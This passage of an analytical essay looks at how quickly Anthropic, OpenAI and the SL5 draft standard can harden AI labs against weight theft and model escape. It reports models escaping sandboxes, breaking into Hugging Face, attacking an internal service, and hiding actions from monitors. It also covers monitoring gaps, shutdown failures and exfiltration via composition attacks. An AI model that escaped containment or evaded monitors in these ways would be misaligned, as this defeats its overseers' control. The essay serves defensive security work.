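Most of the hardening lies between these two, and nobody outside the company can separate Claude's work on it from that of the reassigned engineers. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reports that researchers at Anthropic use the company's strongest internal model to write software and automate engineering. The 150 engineers very likely used Claude as well. A control that Anthropic credits to its staff may therefore consist largely of AI-written code, and a fix for a flaw that Claude found may have taken an engineer a week to test.

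The roadmap gives only finishing dates, which are consistent with a large speedup on each task if the number of tasks also grew. For outsiders to measure the speedup, Anthropic would need to publish something like the hours its engineers spent on each control and an estimate of how long the same work took before they had the models.

### An open connection at an outside firm

In this push, Anthropic overlooked model evaluations, especially those that other firms run. On July 30 it reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. The models were taking cybersecurity tests with their safeguards deliberately switched off, and an outside firm's test environment had an internet connection that should have been closed. According to SC Media, after such incidents Anthropic raised its rating for the risk of models tampering with an organization's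 systems or decisions from "very low" to "low."

Anthropic says its internal security didn't contribute. The models didn't have to break out of anything, because a configuration mistake had left them a way out. An AI check of the configuration might have found the mistake in minutes, but Anthropic had been using its models to check its own sandboxes.

By August 31 Anthropic had built a classifier that blocks a model's attempts to escape a test, moved its riskier cybersecurity sandboxes to stronger isolation and restarted its evaluations. It also had automated monitors search the records of recent internal tests. They found several configuration mistakes that models had used, but no case of a model breaking through the sandbox to reach outside resources that were off limits. The repairs took a month, which is short for a security project. They probably went quickly because there were few systems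 to fix, Anthropic controlled most of them and it had paused the tests in the meantime.

### Flags that waited for a person

The clearest case of slow human judgment at Anthropic comes from model training. In reinforcement learning, a model practices tasks in simulated environments and earns a score for each attempt. Some environments have faults that let the model earn the score without doing the task, which is called reward hacking. Anthropic believes models trained on many such environments become more willing to cause harm in pursuit of a goal, so it screens environments before and during training.

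The screening began as a handful of classifiers and grew into an automated review of every environment. By spring 2026, teams were producing environments faster than the system could vet them, and a person had to judge each one it flagged. Faulty environments were accumulating faster than staff could remove or repair them. Around the same time, Anthropic discovered that configuration errors had caused some training runs to reward or penalize the model's private reasoning. The company tries hard to avoid this because it could teach a model to hide its thoughts.

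In April Anthropic froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. Staff rebuilt the system, wrote a specification that every environment must meet, and tested and repaired the existing environments. They flagged more than 10 percent of the environments in use, and each of these needed repairs and a new certification before it could enter another training run.

A freeze lets reviewers reduce a backlog like this because it stops new work from arriving. A hypothetical lab might add 2,000 environments a month, flag a tenth of them, and have reviewers who can judge 150 flags a month. Its queue would grow by 50 flags a month. During a one-month freeze, the reviewers could clear 150 flags, or three months of accumulated backlog. Afterward the queue would start growing again unless the lab received fewer faulty environments or judged flags faster. A specification helps by preventing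 some faults before anyone has to review them.

As with Glasswing, a better detector without more reviewers would only have made the queue longer. Hurrying the reviewers also risks mistakes. Anthropic found that people had sometimes dismissed correct flags as false alarms, which kept flawed environments in training too long. The company is now making it harder to dismiss a flag, which will presumably mean more work for each reviewer.

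Work again had to wait for human review in the summer. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks after the July incidents. By the end of August most training had resumed, but some environments were still waiting for a person to review them.

These reviews protect the model's behavior, not its weights, but a lab that uses AI to review access or flag suspicious employees would face a similar queue. The lab can usually suspend a suspicious account while a person investigates, whereas a training team that removes every flagged environment loses material it needs, and so has a stronger incentive to approve environments without enough scrutiny.

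### The delay announced in November

On November 30 Anthropic announced that it would postpone training its next model to give its security and alignment work more time. Mathur reports that it moved the start of pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, from November to January. The delay is at least six weeks. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, also reports that the company could extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by then. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the decision.

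Nolan reported that Anthropic had indefinitely moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards in recent months. It was now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. The engineers who moved in April had left their jobs only temporarily, with criteria for going back. Seven months and several stronger models later, the company was still adding people to this work. Not all of these staff work on protecting weights, and the published numbers don't show how many do.

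Anthropic also set up highly restricted computing clusters for training and running its most sensitive models, and Mathur writes that the company plans to move more research into similar environments. This looks like a step from the October prototype toward normal use. However, Mathur does not say that the clusters are cut off from outside networks, and neither does Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, which describes new computing systems to protect the weights.

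*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues for slowing down because the industry has to steer carefully through a dangerous period without stopping altogether. A lab that can't finish its defenses sooner can use a delay to postpone having something more valuable to steal. Six weeks is enough time to fix software, change access rules and move people between teams, but far too little to build a data center or redesign a chip. If pretraining starts in January, it will begin at least five months before the target date for Anthropic's broad security upgrade.

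## OpenAI's hardening of its research clusters, July 2026 onward

Unlike Anthropic, which chose when to start its security push, OpenAI did much of its hardening during an emergency, with parts of its research stopped. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, its agents got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They also compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

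OpenAI made the repairs mainly to keep its models contained, but many of the same controls help protect weights from theft. A spy who has taken over one program in a research cluster, like a model trying to escape, needs to reach other machines and find a way to send data out. OpenAI gave dates for several of its pauses and restarts, so outsiders can estimate how long the work took.

### Stopping the work first

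OpenAI's first repair, made before the break-in, was quick but too narrow. On June 27 a monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity during a hacking test, and on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On July 5 responders found that agents had taken control of a service that many jobs shared. They rebuilt it and closed the routes the agents had used, and the tests resumed on July 7. The next day agents began to escape through a previously unknown flaw. OpenAI gave this chronology in a technical report on August 26.

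The agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and 13. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own side on July 19, connected it to the break-in on July 20 and began containment that day. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused frontier-model inference in its research clusters for every run that could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It could act quickly because a blanket stop doesn't require knowing what each run does.

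Restarting did require that knowledge. OpenAI restored a more limited path for running code "fairly quickly", without saying how many days that took, and then went through its workloads, such as training runs and evaluations, one at a time. Some could resume under the new controls, and others needed changes first.

OpenAI gained a second reason to hurry on August 7, when it could no longer rule out that Astra, a model it was preparing for release, had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework. Under the framework, which is OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities, a model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. The company paused all internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter controls, including encryption and stronger protection for model weights, according to its *Responding to the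 next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

### The August requirements

OpenAI published its new requirements on August 18, and the technical report added detail eight days later. Untrusted code, including any code that a model writes, now needs stronger isolation. Previously each run had its own container. Containers separate programs on the same machine but normally share its kernel, the core of the operating system. Risky code must now run in a virtual machine, which has its own kernel, so an attacker who takes over that kernel still hasn't reached the host. The rule also covers software that a model's output could compromise, probably including programs that open a model's files to grade them.

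OpenAI designed its network rules on the assumption that an attacker will eventually compromise something. One barrier surrounds the sandbox and an independent one surrounds the cluster, so compromising a single workload or service shouldn't be enough to reach the internet or another internal network. RAND's higher security levels also call for independent layers, but across the whole system, not only the network.

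OpenAI also removed shared services that might be vulnerable and reduced standing access. If many workloads use one service with the same credentials, an attacker who takes over that service has a connection to all of them. OpenAI said it was isolating, restricting or replacing the services that risky workloads could still reach.

Finally, OpenAI wanted its own models to attack these boundaries continuously and find weaknesses before an attacker did. In August this was mostly a plan. The company wrote that it was "investing in" the automation and developing the tools, while its existing security teams carried out the initial assessments.

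### What the hardening cost

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. On August 18, a significant number of workloads were still waiting for their new environments, and the company was moving safety and alignment work first. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run restarted on August 28, 39 days after containment began. On September 1, some smaller experimental runs were still on hold, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). A spokesperson said Astra's delay of some weeks was partly because "everything was paused after Hugging Face" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features*).

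Those 39 days overstate how long the migration took. While the largest run was on hold, OpenAI also ran smaller training jobs to see how its models behaved and gather evidence that they were aligned. Collecting that evidence takes time, however quickly engineers configure sandboxes. OpenAI also told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" (Fortune, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026), so it may have needed some of the work for Astra anyway.

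Monitoring continues to use computing power after the migration. OpenAI runs small classifiers on a model's internal activity at every token it produces, and these pass anything worrying to larger models that examine the whole sequence of actions. OpenAI estimated that this takes roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the models being monitored, although the figure varies widely between workloads. At that rate, monitoring models that run on 10,000 chips would take the equivalent of 2,000 more.

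### Why the migration took weeks

A model can write the configuration for a virtual machine and its firewall in minutes. For each workload, though, someone had to find out what network access it needed, decide whether to keep allowing that access, and check that the workload still worked after the change. Under the old setup, network rules varied by workload. Some workloads needed no connection, while others needed a web browser or had to install software packages. Under the new setup, ordinary research workloads can use the cached internet service only if approved case by case.

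A mistake in this step can also create a new security problem. In May, before the break-in, OpenAI accidentally made a spreadsheet task impossible by blocking the agent from the internet, where the files it needed were stored. The agent tried to attack an internal service to get them. A lab that moves a training run offline may make many tasks impossible in the same way, so it has to check the tasks as well as the network settings.

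The following invented numbers illustrate where the time could go. A lab has 400 workloads to move and 20 engineers working eight-hour days. In the second column, AI drafts each configuration and an engineer reads it. In the third, AI also restarts the workload and repairs what breaks, and an engineer checks the result.

| Engineer's time for each workload | By hand | AI drafts the configuration | AI also tests and repairs |
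|---|---|---|---|
| Find out what it needs and agree on its access | 2 hours | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| Write or read the configuration | 3 hours | 0.5 hours | 0.5 hours |
| Restart it and deal with what breaks | 3 hours | 3 hours | 0.5 hours |
| Time for all 400 workloads | 20 working days | 14 working days | 7.5 working days |

Drafting the configurations with AI saves the lab just over a week. Having AI do the testing saves about as much again, but only if the AI has a safe copy of each workload's environment to test in. Most of the remaining time goes to agreeing on what each workload may access. A model could help by listing every connection a workload made in the past month, but somebody still has to judge which were necessary, and the researcher who knows may be busy or may have left.

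The table also leaves out time spent waiting. A workload might need a package that nobody has approved yet, or its owner might want to compare a few days of training before and after the move. OpenAI hasn't published how many workloads it moved or how many hours it spent on them. It said only that the standards required "substantial engineering work" and caused great cost and delay to frontier research.

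### The forecast about security work

In the August 18 post, OpenAI wrote that it expected models "to soon drive most security work", including defense against other models. It gave no date for "soon", no measure of "most" and no evidence beyond its plans for automated testing. Two other accounts of OpenAI's security work provide some evidence.

OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman wrote in *The Defender's Window* in August that AI examined almost all of the company's initial security alerts before a person did. People still made the highest-impact decisions. Brockman also had a publicly available model check his personal website, where it found 13 issues in about 15 minutes and fixed them in about an hour. The test shows how quickly AI can work, but it is a poor guide to securing a research cluster, because the site consists of simple static pages and its only owner could approve every change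 immediately.

OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* describes a company-wide sprint that used its latest models to find and fix flaws, which is closer to the problem a lab faces. More than 250 people worked across over 100 service areas, and the sprint took priority over everything except critical business operations. OpenAI doesn't say how much of the sprint involved its research clusters.

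On the first day, the teams closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, wrote all the patches, and the company undid only 0.53 percent of them. Codex also classed 37 percent of findings as duplicates and helped match flaws to the teams responsible for them. After the company improved its ownership records, teams accepted 90.6 percent of these assignments.

The slow steps came between finding a flaw and fixing it. An agent needed a running copy of the affected service to reproduce a flaw, and building those copies delayed the work, so OpenAI started with the services it could run repeatedly. Agents reproduced 19.5 percent of the findings, and the false-alarm rate after this check was only 0.81 percent. Some of the remaining findings were duplicates or mistakes, but others may have been real flaws that agents couldn't reproduce because the copy lacked something the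 real service had.

OpenAI also found that some fixes its engineers had merged into the code were not yet running on all its machines. Open-source maintainers have a similar problem with releases, but here one company owned both the code and the machines. Agents began checking whether fixes had gone live, but OpenAI didn't let them reopen issues automatically because it hadn't yet worked out how to allow for normal deployment delays.

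OpenAI's models may already do most of its security work, as forecast, if the work is measured by alerts sorted or patches written. Measured by the time people spend, they probably weren't close, since the sprint still occupied more than 250 people. OpenAI could therefore be right about its models' share of the work and still be unable to finish a migration much sooner.

### The September escape

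On September 20, less than a month after the largest run had restarted, an internal research model used a configuration error during training to gain limited internet access. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the upgrades OpenAI had made after July were insufficient.

This time the monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). In August OpenAI had claimed that its new monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in, and the quick alert in September makes that more believable. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours. Under the August rules, staff were expected to pause the work unless they established within 30 minutes that an urgent alert was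 false.

The error had also remained after the August hardening, even though that work focused on network isolation. OpenAI was already building tools that use its models to search for such gaps, but a model in training found one before those tools did. This supports the view that models are good at finding weaknesses in a lab's defenses. It also means the company either hadn't yet run its testing agents on that part of the system or hadn't given them enough time.

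OpenAI paused reinforcement learning and internal inference for its frontier models and had teams of agents try to break out of the research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source components and configuration mistakes in services OpenAI ran. They used these to escape sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet, according to OpenAI's statement in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. Some of the escapes were from hardened virtual machines, which OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* lists as a topic. These machines were OpenAI's main protection against untrusted code in August, so that protection wasn't sufficient alone. The company patched the flaws, tightened network restrictions and resumed on October 1, after 11 days.

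The 11 days are the best evidence in this episode that AI can shorten hardening. The agents searched the whole environment for ways out while it was idle, which a human team would have struggled to do in the same time. However, OpenAI had already spent the summer building the new isolation, so in September it mostly had to repair an existing design. It hasn't said how much of the repair its models did.

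OpenAI's training now runs without internet access. OpenAI made this change much faster than Anthropic thought it could isolate its own networks, but the job was narrower because OpenAI cut off only the environments where models train and run, rather than the whole lab.

OpenAI reported that its agents found no route to the internet that a model "could trivially exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors". Routes that are hard to exploit, or easy to exploit but visible to the monitors, could still exist. A state's hackers would have the patience to use a hard one. They might also accept being discovered if they could copy the weights before anyone stopped them, so a fast shutdown is as important as a good alert.

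### Fixes since October

One flaw the agents found, in the widely used data compression tool Brotli, could have let attackers run their own code on a machine by sending it malicious data. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying mistake in the source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security flaw, but didn't release a new version until after OpenAI told them. The flaw affected software including Bun, whose port to Rust had left its C libraries in place. A lab that audits only the released versions of its dependencies would have had to find the flaw itself, although the correction had been public for months.

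On October 22 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research reported flaws from a pilot review of OpenAI's systems earlier in the year. One flaw could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. Staff monitoring has a similar gap when a lab doesn't record everything employees do. OpenAI said it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups hadn't verified the fixes.

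In November the company reported its most impressive figures for speed. An unreleased model examined the Linux kernel in a series of automated steps, and within 30 hours agents had reproduced 1,724 vulnerabilities. They turned 948 of these into working exploits that would give an ordinary user full control of a machine. The run cost about $1.2 million, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI says its AI pipeline found, patched 948 Linux security flaws* (2026).

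The patches are drafts, despite the word "patched" in the headline. A security researcher reviews each exploit and patch before OpenAI reports the flaw to the kernel's maintainers, and OpenAI expected the patches to be sound "with human expert-guided iteration". At two hours per reproduced flaw, that review would take one person more than a year and a half. OpenAI could install its own patches on its clusters sooner, but it would still want to review and test changes to the software that isolates its workloads.

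OpenAI also replaced the failed shutdown mechanism with a system called Control Room, which gives every research job its own identifier. The software that runs the model must get Control Room's approval before it generates anything. If staff or a monitoring model stop a job, Control Room refuses the next request, and generation ends within 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, it blocks all requests until it recovers, as described in The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. By early November, when the system became public, OpenAI had deployed it across its whole research infrastructure, but the block on failure applied only to frontier research. OpenAI planned to extend the block to the rest within days. OpenAI had written in August that it was developing tools to halt evaluations across the company, so a working version came at most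 two and a half months later.

Control Room takes people out of the urgent decision but gives them more work beforehand. Every job in which a model acts as an agent now needs an approved safety case, a written argument that the job is safe to run. A model can draft one quickly, but if a person has to approve it, researchers may have to wait before each job starts, much as they waited in August for someone to clear their workloads.

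Outsiders may also influence the pace of this work. On November 16 California's attorney general sued OpenAI over its agents' intrusions, citing at least 80 incidents, and asked for court orders that would make the company change how it tests models, according to Inc. Russia (2026). OpenAI denies neglecting safety and says every major developer faces these risks. It has agreed to let METR and three other research groups examine internal models, training data, code and monitoring systems. If the court grants the orders, OpenAI may have to satisfy a judge as well as its own security team before it can call parts of this work finished.

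## Buildings and chips: the Security Level 5 draft standard

OpenAI could cut its model training off from the internet within weeks because it controlled the software and machines involved. But a spy agency can still pick up the faint radio signals that computers give off, tap a cable between two sites, or tamper with a chip before it reaches the lab. Blocking these attacks takes walls and hardware, the main subject of the draft standard the SL5 Task Force published in March 2026.

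Thiergart and colleagues limited this first version to items that a lab has to plan years in advance, such as secure facilities, suitable hardware and the organization needed to vet staff. They argue that a lab has to start on these now to meet the task force's target of 2028 or 2029. The promised six-month switch to SL5 assumes that all of them are already in place.

Nobody can yet check the six months against a complete list of tasks, because the draft covers only the long-lead items. It supplements NIST SP 800-53, a US government catalog of security controls. Most of the controls for existing high-security government systems will also apply, and the task force plans to map them in later versions. Many of these concern software, accounts and configuration, so AI would probably help most with work that the draft doesn't yet list.

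### The rooms around the weights

Under the draft, a lab develops, trains and internally uses its most sensitive models on an air-gapped network. The network can cover several sites, such as an office in San Francisco and a distant data center. Every machine on it, including the researchers' own computers, has to be in a room that meets the relevant parts of ICD 705, the US standard for rooms that hold secret intelligence. Thiergart and colleagues call these rooms Red Zones.

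The walls, floor and ceiling of a Red Zone form an unbroken barrier that also keeps people outside from overhearing conversations. The zone has no windows unless a safety code requires them. People enter through a mantrap, a small space between two interlocking doors where the lab can check each person before the second door opens. Wireless devices, cameras and microphones have to stay outside. Guards must answer an alarm within five minutes if secret material is out in the open, or within 15 if staff have locked it in approved containers. Staff can't lock a running cluster in a container, so a lab would probably have to meet the five-minute limit.

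Shielding in the barrier stops radio signals from escaping. The zone also needs its own power conditioning, because changes in the current a machine draws can reveal what it is doing. The racks that process the most sensitive models get a second metal enclosure, which reduces the power of signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth. Thiergart and colleagues also want the enclosures because an advanced AI model might vary its own machine's emissions to send messages out.

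Shielding is easier to build into a new data center than to add to an existing one, because power cables, cooling pipes and fire-suppression lines pass through the barrier, and signals must not escape through the openings. In a data center that is already running, builders would have to rework those openings around live machines.

Inside this network, smaller isolated zones called weight enclaves hold the weights and the machines that need direct access to them for training, fine-tuning or answering requests. Each enclave occupies a single site. It runs only code that the lab has tested and cryptographically signed, and researchers can't write and run code there interactively. Experiments that AI models write and run happen elsewhere on the network, in confined environments.

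Enclave traffic leaving a Red Zone must travel through hardened, alarmed conduit, even if encrypted. On links between sites, the lab needs two encryption devices in a row from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one product doesn't expose the traffic. Thiergart and colleagues still aren't sure that this would protect a long-distance link from a state attacker.

Incoming data has to wait in a separate staging area until it passes screening, and people review whatever the automated checks flag. This covers both training data and outside code. Thiergart and colleagues regard reliable screening as an unsolved research problem. Screening also adds a step to the dependency updates described earlier, since a lab behind an air gap would have to bring in every new version this way. AI could do the first pass, but an attacker could put instructions in the code to fool the AI reviewer.

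### A cap on what can leave

In case all these barriers fail, Thiergart and colleagues add a physical limit on how fast data can leave a weight enclave. If the weights take up two terabytes (16 trillion bits), copying them out at one megabit (a million bits) a second would take about 185 days. Over an ordinary 10-gigabit link, it would take about 27 minutes.

The limit works even if the attacker controls every program in the enclave, because software can't change the speed of the hardware. The limit also makes a slow response less dangerous. In the two and a half hours that OpenAI's training run continued after September's failed shutdown, a thief limited to one megabit a second could have taken about 1.1 gigabytes, less than 0.1% of the weights.

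One megabit is only an example. Thiergart and colleagues don't set a number, and they list the right threshold among their open questions. They tell labs to base it on the size of the model and the attackers they expect, which is difficult because the limit also restricts useful work. The table assumes four bytes per token and 30 tokens a second sent out by each AI agent.

| Limit on outgoing data | Time for 2 terabytes to leave | AI agents the link can serve |
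|---|---|---|
| 1 megabit a second | 185 days | about 1,000 |
| 10 megabits a second | 18.5 days | about 10,000 |
| 100 megabits a second | 1.9 days | about 100,000 |
| 1 gigabit a second | 4.4 hours | about 1 million |

A lab that had automated much of its research might want to run 100,000 agents, and at that scale a thief would need less than two days to steal the weights. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the method works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs the lab needs to send. They suggest ways to reduce those outputs, such as removing the model's private reasoning from each reply. If nine tokens in ten are private reasoning, one megabit a second could serve about 10,000 agents instead of 1,000. A lab could also move systems that need a lot of data into the enclave, or send out only high-level plans for weaker models to follow.

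A thief can also shrink the model by storing each number less precisely. Using four bits instead of 16, for example, usually leaves a usable model a quarter of the size, which would take 46 days to send at one megabit a second. A lab should therefore base its limit on the smallest copy worth stealing. But a thief who wants to stay hidden can't use the whole link, and sending the full two terabytes over 1 percent of it would take about 51 years.

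Anthropic's existing limit on outgoing data is a weaker defense, because it depends on the network equipment working as configured. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* lists such limits among the security measures for Anthropic's more dangerous models.

When hardware limits the speed of the enclave's outgoing link, a lab has much less software to fix before its weights are reasonably safe from theft over the network. If the enclave ran two million of the billion lines in the earlier example, 20 reviewers could read those in about two months at 2,400 lines a day each, and the lab could put off reviewing the rest. A flaw in the unreviewed lines might still let an attacker disrupt the lab, but it couldn't speed up the link.

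The limit doesn't protect small secrets. An encryption key can be sent out in a fraction of a second, and a one-megabyte description of a training method in eight seconds. The limit also doesn't stop an attacker from altering a model in place.

Disks are another way around the bandwidth limit. Under the draft, transfers between enclaves that exceed the limit go on encrypted disks. One speculative idea is to train a model at several sites by exchanging disks every day. Carrying one two-terabyte disk a day moves data at an average of 185 megabits a second, far above the example limit. The security of those transfers depends on the encryption keys and the people who handle them.

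The hardware for a slow link is simple. Reorganizing research so that people can work over the link is a bigger job, which means moving some tools into the enclave and rewriting others to send less data. Most of this is software work, and a model could do much of it before the building is ready.

### How long a secure building takes

Thiergart and colleagues say a lab has to plan construction years in advance, but they don't estimate how long it takes. According to Nevo, labs also have no finished facility to copy.

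Ordinary data centers give a rough idea of what can go wrong. The first large site of Stargate, the venture that OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank announced in January 2025, is in Abilene, Texas. Palladium's *Wiring Capital to Compute* (2026) reports that its developers had expected to finish in March 2026 but now expect full power as late as mid-2027, a delay of about 15 months. Part of the site already runs OpenAI's workloads. The report also says the partners dropped an expansion of nearly a gigawatt after OpenAI's cash-flow forecasts changed. Neither the delay nor the dropped expansion involved shielding or government security rules.

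A lack of power may delay a site before construction starts. RAND's *AI Data Center Siting on Federal Lands* assessed 31 possible locations and found that nearly every government site lacked enough existing generating capacity for a one-gigawatt data center. Workshop participants thought local opposition and lawsuits could also threaten an approved site. Some states and localities have imposed moratoriums on new data centers, according to Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security*.

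Equipment can also arrive late. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* covers a 2025 report that predicted China would slow deliveries of generators, transformers and other parts to the United States as it diverted them to its own facilities. Avoiding Chinese parts would reduce the risk of tampering, and *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, by the US think tank IAPS, recommends that the government discourage labs from buying them. Labs that avoid them may have fewer suppliers.

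AI could help with the design work by drafting floor plans, checking that every pipe and cable has a suitable shielded opening, and writing the security documents that inspectors read. It can't make concrete cure faster, persuade a county to approve a substation, or test a finished room with a radio receiver. The next table breaks the 30-month building project from the earlier example into stages and adds the six-month firmware audit that followed it. The numbers are invented, and AI is assumed to halve the design stage.

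| Stage | Months without AI | Months with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Design and paperwork | 8 | 4 |
| Construction | 18 | 18 |
| Inspection and testing | 4 | 4 |
| Firmware audit | 6 | 1.2 |
| Total | 36 | 27.2 |

AI saves 8.8 months here, about a quarter of the schedule, because it shortens stages at both ends of construction. A delay as long as Abilene's would cancel that saving and add another six months.

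The draft removes one possible delay by letting a lab's chief security officer or site security manager accredit the building, a job the government does for rooms that hold classified material. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether self-accreditation gives meaningful assurance, since the lab would be inspecting itself. A lab could bring in government inspectors to settle doubts, but it would then have to wait for them.

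Thiergart and colleagues also haven't settled how strong the shielding around the racks must be, or whether a weight enclave needs its own rack, room or building. A lab that starts construction before they decide may have to rebuild, but waiting delays the upgrade. A model could work out the cost of each option in days, which might help the task force decide sooner. The decision also depends on what foreign agencies can detect, and much of that knowledge is probably classified.

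### Encryptors and the certification queue

The encryption devices on links between sites need at least Level 3 certification under FIPS 140-3, a US standard for cryptographic equipment. An approved laboratory tests the device, then a government program reviews the results. The manufacturer goes through this process, so an AI lab can avoid the wait by buying a device that has already passed. It would have to wait only if no certified device met its needs, for example because none was fast enough, or if only one manufacturer had a suitable device, since the draft calls for two suppliers.

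AI can help a manufacturer find flaws before submitting a device and prepare the documents for the testing laboratory. It can also cause delays, because a certificate applies to particular versions of a product. If an AI audit finds a flaw in a certified device's firmware, the corrected version may need another review. The AI lab then has to choose between a certified device with a known flaw and a repaired one without a current certificate. Waiting for the new certificate is safer if the lab also has a second encryptor from another company.

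The National Security Agency certifies stronger devices as Type 1, but only government agencies and their contractors can get them. Thiergart and colleagues suggest these may be preferable if the government cooperates. They haven't decided whether the commercial standard is enough against the most capable states.

A lab with only one site wouldn't need these encryptors, but its researchers would have to work there. That might be hard to accept for a company with staff in San Francisco and a data center in another state.

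### What the chips have to do

The draft's chip requirements are probably the hardest for a lab to meet, because the lab can't build the parts itself. An AI accelerator, the chip that does most of a model's calculations, normally sits in a server with an ordinary processor called the host. The host loads programs and data onto the accelerator and can usually read its memory, so an attacker who takes over the host can copy the weights while the accelerator is using them.

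Confidential computing is meant to prevent this. Before receiving data, the chip proves which code it is running, a step called attestation. The data then arrives encrypted, and the chip decrypts it only inside a protected area that the host can't read. Irregular, an AI security company that published a white paper on the subject with Anthropic, considers the method promising for protecting the weights of models with dangerous capabilities.

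Thiergart and colleagues want accelerators to do this without relying on the host. Each chip would have a secret identity key installed at the factory, control access to its own memory, encrypt traffic to other accelerators, and run only signed code. It would also resist physical tampering, because the weights have to be unencrypted while the chip uses them.

NVIDIA's Blackwell chips fall short in two ways, according to the draft. Their memory isolation and code checks depend on a protected area in the host's processor, so an attacker who defeats that protection can get at the accelerator. The vendors' security claims also exclude physical attacks. That exclusion is reasonable for a cloud customer, whose main worry is other customers and the cloud company's staff, but a state might have an agent in the building or the supply chain.

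Standards for ordinary customers are unlikely to close these gaps soon. In June 2026 the European standards body ETSI published security requirements for AI computing platforms, including secure startup and isolation between users who share an accelerator, according to Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms* (2026). Protecting users from each other is easier than protecting a chip from the machine it is plugged into. The US equivalent, NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), was still a draft in July, and compliance is voluntary. Chipmakers will therefore probably add the SL5 features only if large customers ask for them.

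The labs have to ask for these features early, because a chipmaker can't add them after tapeout, when it sends the finished design to the factory. Thiergart and colleagues write that influence over a vendor's plans "cannot be gained retroactively," but give no typical length for a design cycle. In an August 2023 post that the draft cites, NVIDIA described confidential computing for the H100, a chip from the generation before Blackwell. More than two and a half years later, the draft still listed gaps in Blackwell.

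The wait depends heavily on when a lab asks. In a hypothetical example, a chipmaker releases a new generation every two years and freezes each design a year before release. A lab that submits its requirements a week after a freeze misses that generation and has to wait about three years for the one after it. If AI had helped the lab finish its specification a week earlier, the chip would have arrived two years sooner. Saving a week at any other point in the cycle would not have changed the arrival date.

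Models can also help chipmakers check a design for flaws before tapeout. This may be more valuable than auditing software, since fixing a mistake in finished silicon may require a new chip. After tapeout, the factory has to make the chips and engineers have to test them. The lab then tests a sample to confirm that the host can't read the chip's memory and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware. Some inspections use X-rays or materials analysis, and AI might read the results faster, but the chips still have to go through the machines.

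The draft also requires accelerators to accept only firmware that the manufacturer has signed, even from someone who fully controls the host. This stops a spy from installing altered firmware, but the lab still has to wait for the vendor to fix any flaw that an AI audit finds.

Most large labs would have to go through this with several suppliers. Jang reports in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* that Anthropic uses Amazon, Google and NVIDIA chips, and that OpenAI has signed deals with AMD and Broadcom. Each design has its own security features, and the weights are only as safe as the least secure chip they run on. A lab could shorten the wait by keeping its most sensitive model on whichever chips are ready first, but the others would then be limited to less sensitive work.

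Another obstacle to anti-tamper technology is that the US government has withheld some of its own. Nevo wants agencies to license or release what they can to industry, and to fund research on hardware that resists physical attack. Chipmakers and labs cannot speed up the government's decision to share its technology.

### Running only approved programs

A lab can solve part of the chip problem in software. Suppose an attacker has taken over the host but can run only programs that the lab has approved. Much of an accelerator's work is multiplying the weights, which are large tables of numbers, by the data passing through the model. The attacker uses an approved program to multiply the weights by the identity matrix instead, which leaves them unchanged. A second approved program then sends the result to the host, giving the attacker a copy of the model even though both programs are harmless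 in normal use.

Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack and write that current chips lack a defense against it. One possible defense, from a 2024 research design called Ascend-CC, is for the chip's firmware to check that programs run in an approved order, which requires the vendor's help. The alternative is to join many small programs, called kernels, into one large "fused" kernel that takes in text and returns only the finished reply, so the host has no intermediate result to request. The lab then has to verify that no fused kernel leaks the weights, alone or in combination with the others, and block all other kernels.

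This replaces some of the wait for a chipmaker with software work that AI could speed up. A model could write the fused kernels, test whether they give the same answers as the originals, and draft machine-checked proofs that they don't leak, though engineers would still have to read the specifications. A lab with several kinds of chip would need a separate set of kernels for each, and writing those is the kind of repetitive translation that Claude did for Bun.

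Fused kernels don't fix Blackwell's other weaknesses. If an attacker defeats the host's protection, the chip may no longer block unapproved programs. Fused kernels also don't protect against someone who can physically open the chip. A lab that uses current chips would have to rely more on guards, shielded racks and the limit on outgoing data.

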